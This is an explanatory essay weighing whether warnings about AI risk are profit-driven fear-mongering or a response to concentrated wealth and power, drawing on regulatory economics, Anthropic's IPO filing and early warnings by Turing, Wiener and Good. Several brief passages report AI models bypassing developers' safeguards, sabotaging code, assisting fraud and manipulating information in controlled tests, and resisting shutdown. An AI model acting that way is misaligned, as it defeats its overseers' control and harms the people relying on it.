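# Is concern about AI fear-mongering for profit, or a response to real concentration of wealth and power?

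## The two claims, who makes them, and how to test them

AI risk discourse consists of public claims that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm, from job loss to human extinction. Academics, politicians and campaigners make these claims, and so do the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google. Some of their leaders' warnings concern jobs or cyberattacks, while others concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

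People have long disputed how to interpret warnings about AI from those who build it, and the dispute sharpened in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for about four months, resigned and accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Days later, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole industry to slow down. The Axios reporters wrote that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development, critics see either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing, meaning presenting a product as dangerous so that it seems powerful and valuable.

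### The claims at their strongest

One claim is that the warnings are fear-mongering for profit. They could be profitable by making the product seem powerful, or by bringing in rules that rivals cannot afford to follow. The second route leads to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, argues that audits favor large companies because an audit is a fixed cost that they can absorb easily and a startup cannot. It argues that product liability would fall on large companies because it grows with what a product does. Amodei's essay asks for audits and never mentions liability, which the columnist takes as a sign of his aims.

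The reasoning is weaker for small firms, because a rule that applied only above a certain model size would exempt most of them. It is stronger for a challenger about to reach the frontier and for companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The columnist names Meta as the competitor most exposed.

The fear-mongering claim can be true even if the dangers are real. David Sacks, later its best-known proponent in Washington, said in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries. But he complained that companies had "hyped up" those worries "to a level that there's simply no evidence for" (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

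The rival claim is that AI concentrates power, giving a few people, firms or states a growing share of economic or political control, and that concern about AI is a sensible response. This doesn't require superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or a rogue machine. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes one way it can happen. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on rented cloud infrastructure, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never dealt with the problems in those older markets, so the firms that dominate them start with an advantage in AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that safety rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but such rules would leave those problems and advantages in place.

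### Motive, truth and concentration

Arguments about these claims often confuse three questions: why a speaker gives a warning, whether the warning is true, and whether power is in fact concentrating. Suppose a lock-maker warns the people on a street about burglars. He profits if they believe him, but he may still be right. A neighbour with nothing to sell may sincerely give the same warning and be wrong because she mistook a fox for a prowler. Whether the lock-maker is also buying every other lock shop in town is a third question, and we can't answer it by finding out whether he is honest or whether there are burglars.

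His interest does change how much his word is worth as evidence. Bayes' rule tells a listener to multiply her prior odds that burglars are about by this ratio:

P(he warns | burglars) ÷ P(he warns | no burglars)

If the lock seller would warn of burglars whether or not the street is dangerous, because warnings sell locks, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. The listener should then believe what she believed before he spoke, and should not take his motive as evidence that the street is safe. Exposing a motive removes the warning's weight as evidence but does not show that the warning is false.

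A speaker can try to win back some credibility with a costly signal, a sacrifice that an insincere person would not make. A possible example came in November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. But Sacks had already argued, in the post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), that slowing down is good business because developers face heavy liability for a damaging cyberattack and customers already punish unpredictable models. Even a signal that survives this objection is evidence only about motive, since people can make large sacrifices for false beliefs.

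The distraction hypothesis is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Even an honest and accurate warning could have that effect, so a finding about the speaker's motive would not confirm the hypothesis or rule it out.

### Who holds which position

Many left-wing and academic critics believe both that the doom talk is hype and that corporate power is the real danger. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, bases his case on two of them, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He quotes Whittaker as saying in November 2025 that "we are witnessing the greatest concentration of computational and economic power in history", while the public is occupied with science-fiction scenarios. He credits Zuboff with the phrase "epistemic extortion", for a bargain in which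 people put up with present harms in order to avert a future apocalypse.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) gives a fuller account of how alarm might serve the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix draw on Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of AI hype, to argue that the term "artificial intelligence" itself tends to over-promise. They rely mainly on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panics, in which authorities exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. In the AI case, they argue, the people raising the alarm are the executives, chief scientists and investors behind the product, and their claims that it could destroy civilisation certify its power and therefore its market value. Protesters who then depict AI as a single autonomous menace help the companies without meaning to. This is usually called criti-hype, criticism of a technology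 that accepts and spreads its makers' inflated claims about its power.

The account explains who benefits from the warnings well, but it explains who gives them less well. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves note that some of the field's most revered researchers have given the same warnings and that thousands of people have signed open letters, and most of those people have no frontier model to sell.

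Some hostile critics also think the danger is real. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses "criti-hype" more loosely, to mean the makers' own exaggerated self-criticism. But he regards rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure as a serious risk, and objects that endless round-number predictions of extinction leave the public unable to take it seriously. On the American left, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also seem to regard loss of control as more than a sales pitch, since they want to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

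Critics of regulation make the fear-mongering charge for a different purpose. Sacks was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology as of September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a related charge against Anthropic. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an approval regime or relief from antitrust law.

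In the same post he told them that they held "a duopoly on frontier intelligence". So the leading accuser also says that at least one market is concentrated, and he concludes that the government should not help the companies. The Townhall writer who reprinted the post then called AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, without mentioning the difference.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the education company Coursera, makes a narrower accusation. Ng (2026) says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. His targets include large companies that he says call AI dangerous to block free open-source competitors. He also supports a federal law that would override state limits on AI development. Ng and Sacks have both backed AI startups, so anyone who discounts Amodei's word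 because of his interests should discount theirs too.

Some company leaders warn of both catastrophe and concentrated power. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to wield it. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported his unease at how quickly and accidentally power had gathered in AI companies. He holds that the size of the danger depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, which is also a reason for a careful company to keep competing.

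Two critics who take Amodei at his word reject that reasoning for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but objects that Amodei is proposing how to regulate the AI race while the company he runs, Anthropic, is winning it and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the danger is greater than Amodei admits and calls Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

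Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, makes the concentration claim most bluntly. In an interview that The Economist published on 3 December 2026, he said that history will be "stunned" by the power that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk hold (Hindustan Times, *'History will be stunned'*). He wants governments to take charge because he thinks individual companies can no longer moderate the technology. Gates also fears the machines themselves. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), he lists together the risks that AI might come under the control of bad people and that it might slip out of human control.

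In August 2026 Gates also said that the industry was knowingly playing down the dangers because too much money was at stake, as Weise reported in *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit*. If he is right, companies can profit from silence as easily as from alarm, so we can infer little from a profit motive alone about which way a company's public statements lean. In 2000 a federal judge ruled that Gates's own company, Microsoft, had broken the law to protect its monopoly.

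### Ranking the risks by their evidence

To resolve the dispute, El Louadi sorts the risks into levels by how much evidence there is for each. The first level covers observable risks, including labour displacement, the amplification of bias, and power concentration, which he labels "quantified" and "ongoing". The second covers speculative risks, namely misaligned superintelligence (one with aims that people did not intend) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors). He enters "none observed" for both. He concludes that governments should deal with the first level and that talk of the second is mostly a distraction.

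El Louadi's evidence is uneven. For power concentration, he says four firms control 90 per cent of computing power, citing a speech by Whittaker and a general data page from the research group Epoch AI. His entry for labour, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a forecast, so by his own standard it belongs nearer the speculative end. To show diminishing returns, he notes that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. He concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

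Events in 2026 have made his levels harder to separate. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that AI models bypassed their developers' safeguards in security breaches before the September alarm. According to Axios, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already rattled Washington by then. None of the models was a superintelligence, so "none observed" remains literally correct. But El Louadi had classed ordinary alignment failures as highly tractable problems and asserted, without a source, that catastrophic failures were becoming rarer by orders of magnitude each year. That is harder to defend after such breaches.

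The entry for recursive self-improvement is also out of date. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Logan Kilpatrick of Google spoke in September of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in November that AI cannot yet build its successor without people, though it may be able to soon. All of this comes from interested parties, so a fair entry now would be "Partly observed, on the companies' own account".

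Power concentration is also only partly observable. Anyone can count data centres and measure market shares today, but AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment are forecasts. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on AI where it would once have needed human supporters. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Each of El Louadi's risks seems to have a part that people can measure now and a part they can only argue about, and the ranking doesn't measure how bad either part would be.

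### What each claim predicts

Two measures recur in the evidence on concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from near 0, for many small firms, to 10,000 for a single firm, and four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. Much of the evidence bears on only one of the two claims. A fall in the labour share, for instance, could be evidence of concentration but not of Amodei's motives for writing essays.

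| Kind of evidence | If warnings are fear-mongering for profit | If AI is concentrating wealth and power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic theory of warnings | A warning earns the company more than it costs | No prediction |
| Record of public warnings | Warnings cluster around launches, fundraising and votes, and fade when they become expensive | No clear prediction |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Developers back rules that burden rivals more than themselves | Developers can buy influence over the rules, whether they want more of them or fewer |
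| Experiments on audiences | People who read warnings rate the product as more powerful or valuable | No prediction |
| Surveys | Concern is much rarer among experts with no financial stake | No clear prediction, since opinion is not a measure of power |
| Market measurements | Concentration rises after safety rules take effect | HHI is high or rising in chips, cloud computing or models, and open-weight models fail to catch up |
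| Income and wealth data | No prediction | The labour share falls and the largest fortunes grow faster than the rest |
| Political cases | No prediction | Governments or companies use AI to gain or keep power that once required many people |
| Arguments about the future | The case for danger depends on the makers' own claims about their products | A plausible path leads from present systems to lasting control by a few |

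## How warnings about AI could make money for the companies that issue them

A warning could raise a company's income by making its product look powerful, prompting rules that hurt its rivals, drawing attention away from harm it is already doing, or making it look like the only company fit to handle the danger. These ways of profiting require different audiences to believe different things, and some of them conflict.

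### Danger as proof of capability

In the simplest case, a company says that its model could do something terrible, and listeners infer that the model must be very capable and could do profitable things too. Investors then pay more for shares, customers sign up, and ambitious researchers apply for jobs. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails. He thinks the warnings work as advertising whether or not the speaker intends it, but accepts that the danger may also be real.

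A warning may also make the rest of the company's message more believable. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson points out in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that studies going back to the 1940s found people more persuasive when they admit weaknesses in their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences.

But danger can sell a product only when it comes from the same ability that makes the product useful. A model that finds security flaws for a thief, for example, can also find them for the software's owner. In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. He means to show how absurdly the AI companies behave, but his example also illustrates a danger that wouldn't sell a product, since a burning engine doesn't help a truck carry anything.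 A model's tendency to disobey its users is more like the engine fire than the ability to find security flaws.

If companies warn about AI to sell it, we should expect them to emphasise the dangers of powerful AI, play down the dangers of unreliable AI, and warn most loudly when they are raising money.

In the draft prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic gave about 80 of 261 pages to risks and 48 to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Reporters saw the draft in September 2026. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had given risks about 38 of 277 pages. The length of a risk section is poor evidence that a company is using alarm to attract investors. Jay Ritter, a specialist in IPOs, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going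 public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company leaves out.

Anthropic's final filing seems to count against the idea that warnings about AI make the company money. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, downplays the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is very great, so he is quick to notice understatement, and lawyers write more cautiously than chief executives do. Still, if talk of danger raised the share price, a company selling shares would have reason to say more about it.

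Customers may prefer safe models to dangerous ones. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He had a commercial interest in saying so, but it is hard to see why a firm would trust its accounts to a model that might resist being shut down. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the analyst Trevor Noren said that misbehaving models gave small investors every reason to question whether Anthropic could keep growing.

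### Hype with no due date

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why boasts about the danger of AI have not worn off. Ordinary hype promises something soon, and people lose interest when it fails to appear. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, "deep hype" because it promises to transform civilisation at an undefined date. Nobody can check that promise now, so attention and investment continue.

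He describes nine uncertainties that leave the promise open-ended. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Executives and investors fill the gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined futures that people take for fact because they come from science and technology. Venture capitalists have reason to encourage these futures because they bet on young companies in the hope of enormous returns, and their investment makes the futures look more likely. His main example is OpenAI, which raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 for research on AGI, although researchers could not agree on what AGI was. He argues that fear helps to sustain the cycle as much as hope does, because threats of extinction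 attract attention and make technology leaders look like "ethical guards" of the future.

Belsunces Gonçalves interprets selected statements and does not measure whether any of them brought in money. He treats Altman's warnings, the investor Marc Andreessen's attacks on regulation, and both early and late predicted dates for AGI as support for his account, so it is hard to think of anything an AI executive could say that would count against it. He says at one point that AGI works as a fiction precisely because it is not technically feasible, but elsewhere he calls its feasibility disputed. If AGI is feasible, some of the statements he calls hype were forecasts.

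His argument about money is also out of date. He wrote that AGI lacked a clear path to profit, but Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That revenue comes from existing models, so investors no longer have to rely only on the distant promise of AGI.

### Rules that cost rivals more

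A warning can also make a company money through regulation. The company says that AI is dangerous, legislators decide to act, and the company steers them towards rules that it can afford to follow and its rivals can't. With fewer rivals, it can charge more or sell more.

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), gave the classic account of why a company might want to be regulated. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for its own benefit, because the state has the power to compel people. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, control over entry to the market, action on substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are less attractive because new firms will enter the market to share them. Control over entry keeps new firms out, so he predicted that every industry with enough political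 power would seek it.

Stigler's examples came from transport, oil, banking and licensed occupations. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that voters tolerate such rules because they have little reason to study them, while the industry has a lot at stake and money to spend on campaigns.

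Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how an industry can get such rules while appearing to serve the public. As a government economist reviewing costly regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in removing them. His best-known example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the law passed, as Dwight Lee notes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, so they needed the Baptists' moral case. The Baptists can be sincere, and right about drink. In the AI version, academics and campaigners would be the Baptists and the companies would be the bootleggers, though a chief executive who believes his own warnings could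 be both.

The analogy breaks down in one place. Sunday closing costs a bootlegger nothing, whereas an AI company would have to obey the rules it asked for. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a firm can profit even from a measure that raises its own costs. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less, the market price rises, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when:

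ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

The left side is the rise in price if the dominant firm keeps its output the same. ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and small firms respond to a change in price. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. If a rule adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost, the price rises by $9 ÷ 2.25 = $4, and the dominant firm profits as long as the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost.

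Salop and Scheffman point out that raising rivals' costs is easier than ruining them by selling at a loss, because the firm gives up no profit in the meantime. For example, a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

Much of the cost of AI safety rules would be fixed, however, and a fixed cost doesn't change the cost of one more unit. Economists have traditionally modelled variable costs, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost works by making small firms close or stay out of the market. Suppose a rule costs every developer it covers $5 million a year:

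| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |
| $600 million | 0.83% of revenue | 0.83% of revenue |
| $10 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |

If the rule covers every developer, it would probably put the smallest one out of business. If the rule applies only above a threshold, the smallest developer pays nothing, and the rule doesn't protect the largest developer from that competitor. The heaviest burden then falls on firms just above the threshold, though a cost below 1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to put them out of business. Whether a rule shuts out rivals therefore depends on its design, and some AI laws do have such a threshold.

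Safety rules can hurt even the small firms they exempt. Eric Miller, a consultant writing in the Washington Examiner (*Anthropic Armageddon*, 2026), objects to Amodei's proposal that the federal government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. He argues that this would suppress open-weight models and push out firms without billion-dollar training budgets, so commercial users would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. He also complains that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork, but this objection holds only if the rules apply to firms that small.

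If AI companies issue warnings to get rules that hold back competitors, they would probably favour rules with high fixed compliance costs, thresholds low enough to cover smaller companies, and limits on open-weight models. They would probably oppose rules that protect the public equally well but cost them more as their sales grow, such as liability for harm.

But a company that asks for regulation can't be sure of getting the kind it wants. Stigler himself noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. In 1959, the US government gave the smallest oil refiners import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. Carrigan and Coglianese add that businesses often fight costly rules and lose, and that Congress and the regulators freed airlines and trucking from many controls within about a decade of Stigler's article. They also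 think he was too quick to assume that private and public interests conflict.

According to the Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives US drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 as examples of rules that may have made people safer on balance while hurting small competitors. Large firms could bear the costs far more easily, and many smaller banks disappeared. So even if a safety rule burdens small AI firms, that doesn't prove safety was a pretext.

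### Diversion from present harms

If the distraction hypothesis is right, a company could also profit from warnings about extinction because they take up journalists' and legislators' limited time, and the company avoids the cost of new rules on bias, surveillance or electricity use. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. In *Selling You The End Of The World* (2026), Karl Bode's examples of such problems are software that wrongly refuses medical claims and exhaust from data centres. He also suspects that companies benefit because people who believe a machine has escaped human control may forget to blame the firm that built a faulty product.

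If this account is right, companies would warn mainly about distant harms and say little about the harms they are causing now. Public concern about present harms would also fall as the warnings spread. Researchers can test this second prediction by experiment.

Recent warnings about jobs fit badly with Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that AGI hype displaces near-term concerns, including job losses. Olson observed in 2026 that executives now preferred to warn about jobs and cyberattacks rather than threats to civilisation. Amodei has said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which a company would be unlikely to predict if it wanted legislators to forget about employment. The prediction makes more sense as a boast about capability, because an employer may well pay for software that can do the work of half its junior staff.

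Incentives also count against the idea that companies issue these warnings for profit. If talk of extinction distracts regulators from present harms, every AI company benefits, including those that say nothing. Each company would do best to stay quiet and let a rival take the blame for frightening people.

### The only safe pair of hands

A company can also present itself as the answer to the danger it describes, by saying that powerful AI is coming regardless and that less careful people may build it first. Customers who believe this buy its models, and governments give it contracts or a say in the rules. Altman compared Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model to building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*), though he conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.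 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had already complained that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025).

Huang sells chips to many of the developers that strict rules might stop, and Altman is Anthropic's closest rival. The charge Altman makes can also be made against him. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, Altman's identity and finance venture, which is marketed as infrastructure for the age of AI. On that account, Altman sells both AI and a remedy for the problems it creates.

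Amodei called the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely an "outrageous lie." Nick Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that, according to Anthropic, Amodei had advocated a national transparency standard that would also bind the company. But Hindustan Times read Anthropic's prospectus as suggesting that the company is best placed to deal with the risk, which is a milder version of the view Amodei denied.

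Newport doesn't think a company can honestly warn that its products might cause mass harm and keep building them. In his view, it must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, unless it doesn't believe the warning, in which case it is frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Anthropic answers, in a June 2026 post that Bode quotes, that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. That is a coherent third possibility, but it is also the belief that suits Anthropic best. Whether it is true depends on whether a careful company at the frontier restrains its rivals or makes them hurry, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge.

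We would expect a company that follows this strategy to advertise how much safer it is than its rivals and to resist any outsider who could overrule it. Anthropic's behaviour is mixed. Mowshowitz notes that it will admit embedded outside evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but also that a special class of shares will let its founders largely run the company indefinitely.

The strategy is risky because it commits the company to a standard it may fail to meet. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company that had never emphasized safety would lose less from the same accident. The strategy is also hard to combine with using AI's dangers to sell products, because customers must believe that AI in general is frightening but that this company's AI is not.

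### What fear costs, and why tobacco and oil companies hid their dangers

Fear of AI also harms the companies, which reduces the profit from any of these strategies. In April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief said AI companies needed to do "a much better job" of talking about AI, at a time when industry leaders were facing personal attacks, Fortune reported. In September OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, and Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its own share sale amid the mounting risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. Poor test results are themselves a reason to delay a model, but releasing it anyway is especially hard for a company that has called such failures potentially catastrophic.

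Warnings can also help people who sue AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, and plaintiffs could use an old warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Legislators who take the warnings seriously may write laws that hurt the largest companies most, such as the ban on uncontrollable AI that Casar and Sanders want. The fear-mongering claim holds only if companies expect to gain more from their warnings than they lose.

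Tobacco and oil companies seem to have made a similar calculation and decided to hide the danger. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who found that corporations and think tanks manufactured uncertainty about tobacco and climate change, partly to delay regulation. He sees a resemblance to the uncertainty around AGI. But a warning that AI may kill everyone gives legislators a reason to act rather than wait, unlike doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. One of Newport's readers similarly replied to him that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal them.

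Cigarette and oil companies most likely didn't advertise the dangers of their products because the dangers made those products no more attractive. Lung cancer isn't a sign of a better cigarette, and a warmer climate doesn't mean that petrol contains more energy. Smokers were also already dying, so an admission would have given their lawyers evidence and other smokers a reason to quit, whereas nobody can sue an AI company over an extinction that hasn't happened. Investors valued cigarette and oil companies largely for steady sales, which alarm could only reduce, while much of an AI company's value depends on what its models may do in future. The reliable remedy for smoking is to stop, but an AI company can sell safer AI as the remedy for the dangers it warns about.

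Those differences apply to only some of AI's dangers. When a chatbot gives a user harmful advice or a data centre pollutes a neighbourhood, the victims exist now, they can sue, and the product looks no more capable. A company that cared only about profit would have reason to play down those harms, as tobacco companies did with cancer, and to save its public warnings for dangers that are remote or make its products look powerful. Anthropic doesn't fit that description neatly. Hindustan Times noted that it has published research in which its own models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests. Such findings are poor advertising for a model's power because they make it look unreliable, though they might suit a company that wants customers to think of it as the honest one.

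## The record of warnings: who gave them, when, and at what cost

### Warnings before there was an industry

Mathematicians warned that machines might take control decades before anyone could raise money by saying so. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, argued in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the idea from Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, and he expected intellectuals to oppose the research for fear of losing their jobs.

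In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how people might lose control of machines, starting from programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program scored each possible move by weighing factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, then played the move with the highest score. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to those that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, who no longer fully controlled how it played.

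Wiener thought a fast machine could do its damage before anyone understood what it was doing, so people might not know they needed to switch it off. He also thought a machine would pursue the score it was given even if that score left out something people wanted. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from a badly designed war game might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. A bottle factory set to maximise output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles.

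In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good added the idea of runaway improvement. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

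Good thought such a machine was dangerous, but he also wrote that human survival depended on building it early, according to a page of quotations from Roanoke College. He had no AI company, and his example weighs against the argument, often made by critics of Anthropic, that nobody who truly feared AI would build it.

None of the three had an AI product to sell, so the case for danger can't have begun as a sales pitch. A company could still have adopted the old arguments because they were useful. The arguments could also be wrong, since Wiener was reasoning from checkers programs and Good from a hypothetical machine.

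### Private emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders of OpenAI had something to gain from AI, but some of their fears appear in private emails to each other. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and its founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. They were negotiating the terms of a for-profit company with Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, according to the account OpenAI (2024) published with the emails.

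On 20 September 2017 OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told their fellow co-founder Elon Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create one, and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

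Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the same email, whose writers asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They couldn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, a post he later got, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* noted.

These emails are better evidence of sincerity than a speech would be, because the founders weren't writing for customers or legislators and they risked losing a major donor. But the fear also gave Sutskever and Brockman a principled reason to refuse Musk control. They admitted in the same message that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

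Four months later Brockman wrote to Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and do more about safety than the "fig leaf" he saw at other institutions. In the same email he said that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people were very eager to invest. He also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman seems to have believed the warning and also to have known that it was valuable to OpenAI.

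OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019. Musk, who founded the rival company xAI in 2023, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its defence, so they may favour the company. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that the trial put much more on the record, including Brockman's private diaries.

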